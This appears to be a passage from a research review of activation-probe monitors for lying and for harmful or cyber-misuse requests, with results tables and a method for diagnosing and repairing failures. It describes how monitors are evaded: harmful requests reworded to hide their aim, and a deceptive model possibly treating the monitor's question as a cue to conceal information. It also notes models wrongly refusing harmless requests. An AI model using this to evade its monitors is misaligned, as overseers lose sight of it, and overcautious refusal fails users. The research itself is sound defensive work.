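The last column comes from a polarity test that varies obedience instead of wording. For example, a user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but obeys it. Most of the earlier probes rated the obedient wrong answers as more truthful than the disobedient correct ones. When a model is prompted to play a flat-earther, a true answer also disobeys the prompt. This may explain why several probes failed when the true and false answers both came after the same character prompt.

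To train their new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so that truth and obedience conflicted. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 on role-play is good evidence that the added questions helped. The failures also have causes other than obedience. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

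A probe that tracks the model's ordinary beliefs this closely would probably also flag Ana's sarcasm, because her remark is false. To tell sarcasm from lying, a monitor also needs some sign of what the speaker wants the listener to believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers a hint that activations contain information about more than truth. It trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods that they didn't, and this probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. It is unknown whether there is a similar signal for sarcasm. A tester could look for one with pairs like Ana's, in which the same false remark is a joke in one version and a lie in the other.

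## Results for harm and misuse monitors

A harm monitor that responds to words rather than meaning flags harmless requests that contain alarming words and misses harmful requests that are mildly worded. Published tests cover the false alarms much better than the misses. They also show that a monitor can respond to something other than single words, such as the format or topic of a request.

### Harmful questions and harmless instructions

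In the first experiment of *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained harm probes on seven models. The harmless training texts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the range of accuracy across models, first on new texts from the training collections and then on three other collections.

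| Test texts | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Same collections as in training | 99–100% | 99% |
| Dolly (all harmless) | 79–88% | 89–95% |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 11–31% | 0–8% |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 12–43% | 0–15% |

On new collections, the probes mostly failed by missing harmful requests. A probe that relied on alarming words should have caught many of these requests, because AdvBench and HarmBench contain plenty of such words. Format is a more likely cause. The harmful training texts are mostly questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that has learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless will miss harmful instructions. Format can't explain everything, though, because Dolly contains many ordinary questions and the probes classified most of its texts as harmless.

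A second experiment also suggests that the probes respond to phrasing. Wang and colleagues trained probes on AdvBench, HarmBench and two other collections of harmful texts. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in them with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewrites. When GPT-4o also rephrased the rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged at most 17%. Both versions lack the harmful words, so the probes must have reacted to something else, probably the typical phrasing of each collection. Clumsy wording such as "a bread" may also have contributed, since rephrasing would have removed it.

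The evidence about words themselves is less complete. The word-based naive Bayes classifier nearly matched the probes, but only on texts like the training data. Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on XSTest, a 2023 collection by Paul Röttger and colleagues that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues give only this range and don't say which models or training sets it covers. Many XSTest prompts are questions, so a probe trained on harmful questions could flag them for their format as well as their words.

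When Wang and colleagues prompted three models to classify texts as safe or unsafe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the texts from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, including harmful requests that the probes missed. Training the probes on a different layer didn't help much. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught only 23% to 46% of the AdvBench requests.

### Matched requests on dangerous topics

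Schwarz removed many of these differences in format and topic by testing probes on 450 matched pairs, each with a harmless and a harmful request on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, the harmless request might be about analysing a malicious program in an authorised investigation, and the harmful one about deploying it. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed every pair.

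For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference-of-averages direction from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, using maximum pooling, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests. The resulting probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on 320 further AdvBench requests and the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. The table shows the same probes' results on the main test set of 70 pairs. The last column gives the error after refitting the threshold on other matched pairs.

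| Model | AUROC | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmless requests flagged | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 23% |

The probes usually gave the harmful request in a pair the higher score, with pair ranking between 0.829 and 0.929. But at the original thresholds they flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests and 94% to 100% of the harmful ones. On the other 380 pairs, which Schwarz divided into three sets, the probes flagged between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests.

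A probe can rank pairs well even when no single threshold reliably separates harmful from harmless requests, because some topics are more alarming than others. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 7, while a harmful request about fraud scores 6 and its partner scores 4. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request. Refitting the threshold can't fix this, so the error stayed at 23% or more.

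Schwarz calls this pattern an entanglement wall. To show it, a probe had to do very well on the original task, lose a lot of AUROC on matched pairs and keep making many errors after refitting. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, and the other two gave mixed results because their losses or errors were not clearly large enough.

Other classifiers trained on the same 200 texts made the opposite mistake. Logistic regression and two kinds of non-linear classifier flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in the main set, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression ranked requests better, however, with an AUROC of 0.799 to 0.893.

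A TF-IDF baseline, which uses only the words in a text, did almost as well as the probes on the original task. Trained on the same texts, it had an AUROC of 0.976 on that task but only 0.535 on the matched pairs, where the probes had at least 0.701. The probes therefore seem to use some information beyond the vocabulary they were trained on, though 200 texts are very few for a lexical baseline.

### Recovery with better training data

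Schwarz got much better separation from the activations by training classifiers on some of the matched pairs and testing them on others. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models, with error rates of 4% to 11%. Classifiers trained on the main set also reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets.

This recovery doesn't show that the classifiers learned meaning. TF-IDF classifiers trained on matched pairs reached 0.955 on the main set, so harmful and harmless requests still differ in vocabulary. They may also differ in form, since a language model used to check the pairs classified 93% as sharing a topic but only 72% as similar in form. The model agreed with Schwarz's labels for 94% of the requests.

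More varied training data also helped, without any matched labels. Schwarz built probes from 3,008 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, using methods that account for how activations normally vary. The probes' AUROC on the main set was 0.943 to 0.974. With thresholds set on separate data, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, they flagged 5% to 14% of harmless requests but caught 56% to 91% of harmful ones. The training data, prompt format and pooling rule changed at once, so we can't tell which change helped most.

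### Why the two studies disagree on XSTest

Schwarz's main probes flagged at most 3 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, while Wang and colleagues report false-positive rates of 40% to 80%. Neither study explains the gap, but differences in their training data and thresholds are likely causes.

Schwarz used instructions for both the harmful and the harmless training texts, so phrasing a prompt as a question did not make it look more harmful. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, only the harmful texts were mostly questions, which would push XSTest prompts towards the harmful side. Schwarz also set the threshold near the bottom of the AdvBench scores, so almost any text that scores below typical AdvBench requests passes. Wang and colleagues used a support vector machine, which places its boundary between the two training classes. A prompt that falls between ordinary instructions and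 requests about serious crimes could therefore pass Schwarz's monitor and be flagged by Wang and colleagues'.

Scoring XSTest with both training sets and both thresholds would show how much the training set and the threshold each contribute. Until someone does this, the low rate in Schwarz's study is weak evidence that those probes respond to the prompts' meaning rather than their wording. The same probes flagged most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs, which scored much higher than the XSTest prompts.

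XSTest includes prompts that use alarming words for harmless topics, such as killing a Python process, while the matched pairs include harmless requests on dangerous topics, such as analysing malware for an authorised investigation. A probe that detects dangerous topics can do well on XSTest and badly on the matched pairs, so a harm monitor needs both kinds of test. Both studies used only the harmless XSTest prompts, so a monitor that flags nothing would have scored perfectly on them.

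### High-stakes conversations, signal words and jokes

McKenzie and colleagues got much better transfer with probes for high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations that varied in tone, length, style and language. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91 on six other test sets, which included medical notes, requests to use software tools and ordinary chats.

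The varied training data and the removal of texts with telltale words probably helped. The task may also be easier than detecting harm. A question about chest pain is high-stakes whatever the user intends, so a probe that follows the topic will often be right, but a harm monitor has to separate good and bad requests on the same topic. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test conversations, and McKenzie and colleagues removed those it labelled ambiguous.

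McKenzie and colleagues then wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. In one, a user had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and asked whether this was very wrong. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency", which is good evidence that the word caused the error. Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of prompts that really were high-stakes. The researchers suggest that the monitored model may have misread the user's intent. They report these failures as examples and give no error rates, so we can't tell how common the failures are.

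### Adding a text monitor

A second monitor that reads the text can correct some of the probe's errors. McKenzie and colleagues used a language model to score the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. This usually gave a higher AUROC than either monitor alone, even when the text monitor was small and did worse than the probe. In one comparison, using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of cases gave about the same AUROC as using it on all of them. Combining the probe with the strongest text monitor, Llama-3.3-70B, did not improve on that monitor's accuracy, but came close to it with much less compute.

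These gains are averages over the ordinary test sets, not the handwritten prompts. The text monitor receives only cases near the middle of the probe's ranking, so it can't correct mistakes where the probe's score is extreme. If the word "emergency" moves a harmless prompt far above the median, the probe's classification stands. A tester should therefore check how many inverted items would reach the text monitor.

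The median rule also depends on the share of high-stakes conversations in the test data. McKenzie and colleagues used equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so the median lay near the boundary between them. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, the median lies among the low-stakes ones, and the rule would send the wrong cases for review. A fixed band of scores around the threshold avoids this problem.

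### Evidence from more than a few tokens

Many monitors that score a conversation as the model generates it rely on the highest score so far, so one alarming term can cause a false positive. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in monitors for biological and chemical weapons (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*).

The probe averages token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. During training, the conversation's score is the mean of its eight highest-scoring windows. Training also penalizes very uneven scores on harmless conversations. The aim is to make the probe rely on evidence from several places instead of a single term.

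However, the eight windows can overlap, so one token can raise all of them. Suppose one token scores 32 and every other token scores 0. All 16 windows that contain this token have a mean of 2, so the eight highest windows also average 2. A passage where every token scores 2 would get the same average. Averaging alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the penalty has to discourage isolated peaks.

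In biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.974 for an earlier probe that gives the highest-scoring windows the most weight. It also improved detection at a 1% false-positive rate by about 36%. Most of the improvement at low false-positive rates came from averaging the eight windows, with less from the penalty.

A more direct test used 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and translations, that contained alarming biology terms. A language model had rated each prompt clearly innocent. All the probes and a fine-tuned text classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new method's AUROC was higher than the earlier probe's by 1.5 percentage points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3, but another probe scored even higher on both models. Better handling of alarming words is therefore probably not the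 only cause of the new method's large gain elsewhere.

In two examples, the earlier probe flagged a novelist's request for names for fictional diseases, and the new one did not. But most probes, including the new one, still flagged players asking for advice on a game about spreading a disease. He et al. also report false alarms in long expert discussions, where harmless technical terms appear throughout, so using evidence from several places in the text does not prevent the error.

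### Monitors built for real use

Two studies tested cybersecurity monitors on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues used synthetic conversations about security and shorter requests selected by security experts, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. Alfano, Stein and colleagues tested their Iris Cyber Probe on 750 harmless security requests from an existing benchmark (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The table gives the share of harmless texts that each monitor flagged.

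| Monitor | Ordinary coding use | Short security requests | Security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading text | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.56% | 5.7% | — |
| Kimi K3, reading text | 0.03% | 2.9% | — |

The two groups used different test sets and thresholds, so only monitors from the same study are comparable. The Gemini probe flagged hard harmless requests no more often than the text monitors did. The Iris probe flagged about twice as many hard harmless requests as Kimi K3 did, but it also caught slightly more of the 1,000 harmful requests (78.7% against 75.5%).

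Both probes raised false alarms about ten times as often on short security requests as in ordinary coding use. The overall false alarm rate can therefore be low while people who work in security face a much higher one.

The Gemini rates partly reflect which mistakes Kramár and colleagues chose to prioritize. Their overall error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a hard harmless request. They included hard harmless requests in the training data but not in the data used to set the threshold.

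These rates are far below the 69% to 99% in Schwarz's main test. Training on hard harmless examples probably explains part of the difference, but the tests also differ in that neither set of short security requests comes in matched pairs. A request to explain a past breach may differ from an attack request in topic, phrasing and vocabulary, so a monitor could leave it unflagged without detecting the user's purpose. Running both monitors on matched pairs would be a harder test.

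The pooling rule also made a large difference in the Gemini results. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens flagged 8% of the harmless security conversations and missed 63% of the attacks spread over several turns. When the same probe instead took the maximum of running averages, it missed only 5% of these attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. Kramár and colleagues used the same method to choose each threshold. Their selected probe takes the maximum over short windows and falls between these two, missing 26% of the attacks.

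Adding a text monitor helped here too. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain, and the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though this result had large uncertainty.

### Harmless passages in harmful conversations

Alfano and colleagues also tested whether a monitor stops flagging when a conversation becomes harmless again. They divided conversations with AI agents into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each passage. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the Iris probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3.

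The probe flagged 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless conversations, but 21% of the passages labelled harmless in conversations that also contained harm. It may be reacting to the topic or to earlier requests, in which case it could flag a refusal as well as the request that prompted it. Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged passages and found that many did appear harmful, so some of these false alarms are probably labelling errors. They don't report what share, so the true false-alarm rate is unclear.

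Training probes on labels for individual passages clearly helped them locate harm. They ranked passages much better than otherwise identical probes trained on one label per conversation, though they were slightly worse at ranking whole conversations. A developer who tests only whole conversations could therefore choose the probe that is worse at recognising a harmless reply.

### Mild words in harmful requests

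There is little direct evidence on euphemism. McKenzie and colleagues found that approving or ethical-sounding language could make their probe miss a harmful aim. Reassuring phrases such as "minor wound" were also associated with low stakes in their training data, and the probe sometimes scored serious situations too low when such a phrase appeared. These observations are qualitative and have no error rates.

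Kramár and colleagues tested monitors on a broader kind of disguise. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attack requests to make the aim less obvious, and used another model to check that the resulting answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 9% of the original requests and 42% of the rewritten ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 9% and 21%. The rewrites changed the length and setting as well as the vocabulary, so mild wording may explain only part of the increase in misses.

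Alfano and colleagues give an example in the other direction, a destructive request presented as routine office work. The Iris probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3 missed it. The researchers selected this example themselves, so it shows only that a probe can sometimes detect harm behind ordinary wording.

A controlled test would state the same aim in mild and blunt words, and pair each version with a harmless request in similar words. For example, "How do I borrow my brother's bike without him finding out?" and "How do I steal my brother's bike?" have much the same aim. Their harmless counterparts could be "How do I borrow a library book?" and "How do I steal second base?" If the monitor flags the blunt bike request but not the mild one, the wording at least partly explains the miss.

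## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing the monitor

A monitor can fail on inverted items for four reasons. Readers may dispute the labels. The model may get the meaning of the text wrong. The model may get the meaning right, but the activation that the monitor reads may not contain it. Or the activation may contain information about both the words and the meaning, and the probe may give the words too much weight. Each cause needs a different repair, so the tester should look for the cause before changing anything.

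If the monitor also fails on congruent items it used to get right, the model may have changed. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes on a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps. The information was still there, and mapping the new activations back onto the old ones restored the probes.

### Four checks

The tester should check the labels first, because a monitor can't be wrong about a text whose meaning readers dispute. If five readers have already checked every item, the tester only needs to check whether the errors cluster on items where one reader disagreed with the others. If they do, the tester should repair the test before changing the monitor.

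Next, the tester asks the model a direct question, such as "Is this good news for the patient?", and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A right answer shows that the model can understand the text. A wrong answer is less informative, because models often respond internally to a negation but still answer wrongly. *Legible Failures* (2026) gives further evidence of this from eight models that mixed up which details in a text belonged together. Where a probe's reading disagreed with a model's output, shifting the activations towards the probe's reading made all eight more accurate. Tillman and Mossing found that probes detected false answers to obscure factual questions much better than the model did when asked.

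The tester then trains a new probe on matched pairs, keeping the layer, token and pooling rule the same. If the new probe classifies held-out inversions correctly, the old one was giving too much weight to the words. If it fails, the tester trains probes at other layers and tokens. If one of those works, the monitor was reading the wrong layer or token. If every probe fails but the model answers correctly, the model may compute the meaning only when asked. If the probes and the answers all fail, the model probably gets the meaning of the text wrong, and the developer needs a different model to read it.

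Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes to detect when Llama-3.1-8B is being evaluated, but one relied on the format of the text instead. This probe, trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, classified 94.5% of chat requests rewritten in a benchmark format as evaluations. A new probe at the same layer and token, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, made this mistake on only 7.2%, so the fault lay in the old probe's training rather than its layer or token. However, all the chat requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection and the evaluation texts came from others. The training and test texts shared these sources, so the new probe may have learned to recognise a text's source rather than its purpose.

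### Why a probe can prefer words to meaning

A probe can rely on words even when meaning alone would classify its training data perfectly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for probes that leave the widest possible gap between the classes. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on separable data.

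Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for meaning and one for words. Two ordinary training texts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two inversions with very clear meanings lie at (5, −1) and (−5, 1). The meaning coordinate alone classifies all four correctly, but it leaves a gap of only 1 on each side of the boundary. Weighting both coordinates equally widens the gap to 1.41, so training results in equal weights. A new inversion at (1, −2) then falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

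Adding inversions at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the training data would reduce the probe's weight on words to zero. Inversions with a subtle meaning are the most useful to add, because those with an obvious meaning may leave the probe unchanged.

### A worked case

In this invented case, a monitor labels hospital messages as good or bad news. It averages the activations at layer 12 of a 32-layer model. The test has 200 matched pairs, 50 each for negation, sarcasm, domain-reversed terms and euphemism. The two texts in a pair share a polar word, which agrees with the meaning of the congruent text and opposes the meaning of the inverted one. The monitor mislabels 140 of the 200 inverted texts.

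Five readers with medical training disagree on 20 of the inversions, 14 of which the monitor got wrong. The tester drops these 20 pairs, which leaves 45 of each type. The remaining 126 errors divide almost equally between good news in bad words and bad news in good words. Moving the threshold would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

The table shows the remaining checks. The tester trains the new probes and the lexical baseline on some pairs, tests them on others, and uses separate pairs to pick the new layer and token.

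| Method | Congruent texts right | Inversions right |
|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 169 of 180 | 54 of 180 |
| Asking the model | 171 of 180 | 162 of 180 |
| New probe, same layer and pooling | 137 of 180 | 120 of 180 |
| New probe, layer 20, last token | 164 of 180 | 158 of 180 |
| Lexical baseline | 92 of 180 | 90 of 180 |

The model understands at least 90% of the inversions, so misunderstanding can explain few of the errors. Retraining the probe at layer 12 lets it classify 66 more inversions correctly, which suggests the old probe relied too much on words. Moving the probe to another layer adds another 38, so layer 12 also shows the meaning poorly. The lexical baseline is near chance, so the new probes aren't simply using leftover vocabulary cues.

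The drop from 169 to 137 on congruent texts also makes sense, because the old probe got most of those right by following the words, and the balanced training pairs removed that shortcut. Before giving up on layer 12, the tester should retrain the probe there on half the pairs. If accuracy is much lower than with all the pairs, the probe may just need more examples.

### Repairs and their costs

Adding opposites to the training data addresses the monitor's excessive reliance on words, and earlier results for truth probes support this approach. Most of the work is in writing and checking the texts. Changing the layer or pooling rule requires no new texts beyond the matched pairs, but it requires retraining the monitor and fully retesting it, including on long texts in which one harmful sentence is easy to miss. Tillman and Mossing got the best results from a layer about 75% of the way through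 GPT-4o, and found that taking the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens made ordinary probes worse.

Moving the threshold is the cheapest repair, but it helps only when the scores have shifted. To choose a new threshold, a developer can use the expected cost per text, which *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) computes as

p(1 − d)M + (1 − p)fA

where p is the share of texts that the monitor should flag, d the share of those it catches, f the false-positive rate, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Its example assumes that p is 2%, M is $50 and A is $0.42. Per thousand texts, one more percentage point of detection then saves $10, and one more point of false positives costs about $4.12. Lowering the threshold pays if each extra point of detection adds fewer than about 2.4 points of false positives.

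Sending cases that score near the threshold to a text monitor leaves the probe unchanged and adds compute only for those cases. But if only 30 of the 126 errors in the worked case score near the threshold, even a perfect text monitor would leave the other 96 uncorrected.

### Asking the monitoring question before reading the activations

In prompted probing, the developer adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trains the probe on the activation at the end of the prompt. Tillman and Mossing found that this helped most when labelled data was scarce. Asking the question only after the text worked almost as well as also stating it beforehand, and it takes less compute when there are several questions because the model processes the text only once. With enough training data, the probes did better than the model's own yes-or-no answer. Combining the probe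 with the model's answer gave no clear improvement over the better of the two.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the added prompt matters. They trained probes to detect malicious requests on 13 benchmarks, holding out each in turn for testing. They added an instruction of up to about 29 tokens to the model's stored computation and discarded it after reading the activation, so the model didn't have to process the request again. The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with using no instruction. "Detection" is the share of malicious requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

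| Added instruction | Llama AUROC | Llama detection | Gemma AUROC | Gemma detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.6 | +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +2.7 | +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +3.2 | +24.2 |

A third model, Qwen, gained little from any of these instructions. In the other two, meaningless labels improved AUROC almost as much as the real ones, so most of the gain can't come from telling the model what to look for. Naming the real classes did help at the strict threshold, although detection rates there vary a lot. The benchmarks weren't designed as inversions, so it is unclear whether the question makes a probe rely more on meaning.

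The direction a probe finds can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for evaluation awareness by placing the same tasks in differently worded prompts. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for the same wording on different tasks. Noël changed the wording that distinguished the two classes, whereas prompted probing adds the same question to every text, so its directions may vary less. A developer should still compare several wordings of the question and retest after changing it.

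Tillman and Mossing also warn that a deceptive model could treat the monitoring question as a signal to hide information. A probe that reads the original activations gives no such signal.

### Learning from a few positive examples

A developer may have only a handful of real cases that the monitor missed. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, using 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

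GPT-4o mini also wrote more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives with this synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but adding 10 or 20 times as many synthetic examples made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the generator's style. The benefit of extra negatives did not clearly carry over from email spam to text-message spam, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 3.1 points.

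For inversions, the choice of negatives probably matters more than their number. If five missed requests all mention a bank and the thousand harmless texts never do, the monitor can separate the two groups perfectly by the word "bank" alone. The developer should write a harmless partner with similar wording for each positive and give these partners extra weight in training, so that the ordinary texts don't outweigh them.

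### Leaving out one type of inversion

A repaired monitor may have learned a rule such as "reverse the score when 'not' appears". It would then pass a test on new negated sentences and still fail on sarcasm.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found this kind of narrow learning when they fine-tuned a classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples that people had edited to change the label. Compared with training on the same number of ordinary examples, training on edits that inserted words raised accuracy from 75% to 79% on other insertions but lowered it from 69% to 55% on edits that changed a negation. They also showed mathematically that editing only some of the features that determine a label can make a classifier neglect the rest.

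They retrained the whole classifier. Retraining only the last layer is closer to training a probe, but it has a similar limit. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retraining the last layer on balanced data can help the worst-affected groups but leaves the classifier vulnerable to misleading cues.

The tester should therefore train on three types of inversion, test on the fourth, and repeat until each type has been left out once. In the worked case, suppose the new probe gets 39 of 45 sarcastic inversions right when its training includes other sarcastic items, but only 25 when it doesn't. The second result is consistent with guessing, so the probe trained with sarcastic items has learned something about them that it didn't learn from the other three types. The developer can still train the final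 monitor on all four types, but the lower figure is a better guide to how it will handle a type missing from its training.

### Does the model use the probe's direction?

A probe can read information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general limit of probes. Some researchers therefore propose an ablation check, which removes the probe's direction from the activations as the model runs. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, the activation h becomes

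h′ = h − (h · u)u

The tester then measures whether removing the direction changes the model's behaviour more than removing a random direction does. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes the direction at three points in every layer so that later layers can't restore it. It also repeats the procedure with a direction that had failed earlier tests, to check that the intervention isn't just disrupting the model.

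Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a finer version of this test to the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues. They split Gemma-2-9B's activations into features and removed some of them while the model, instructed to deceive, judged statements true or false. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 9% when they chose the features on half the data and tested on the other half. The probe therefore relies on some features that the model uses and others that affect the model's answers less.

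In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) objects that removing one direction doesn't remove the information. If an activation contains the same fact twice, as (y, y), deleting the first copy makes the old probe fail, but a new probe can read the second. In Jiang's small models, new probes recovered almost all their accuracy after such a deletion. On two tasks, removing one direction lowered the models' accuracy by at most 5%. Removing up to 100 directions, each found by a new probe, eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing as many random directions eliminated at most 4%. But Kumar and colleagues show that this repeated deletion can also remove correlated features that the model needs for other reasons, so even a large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model used the property.

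A monitor that only detects something doesn't need to pass this check. *From Correlation to Cause* tested features in GPT-2 that indicate which person in a sentence receives an object. After the researchers reworded the sentences, the features still detected the right name with an AUROC of 1.00, although removing them affected the output less than half as much as before. A monitor can also pass the check and still be wrong. A model may use a direction for alarming words when it wrongly refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, and a monitor built on that direction would make the same mistake.

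Whether the model uses the direction matters more when the monitor is meant to detect the model's own intentions, or when a developer wants to change behaviour by altering the activations. If the model doesn't use what the probe reads, further training could break the probe's correlation with the behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. For sentiment or for harm in a user's request, a correlation that holds on unfamiliar inversions is enough. In those cases, the developer learns more from leaving one type of inversion out of the probe's training data and testing on it than from ablation.
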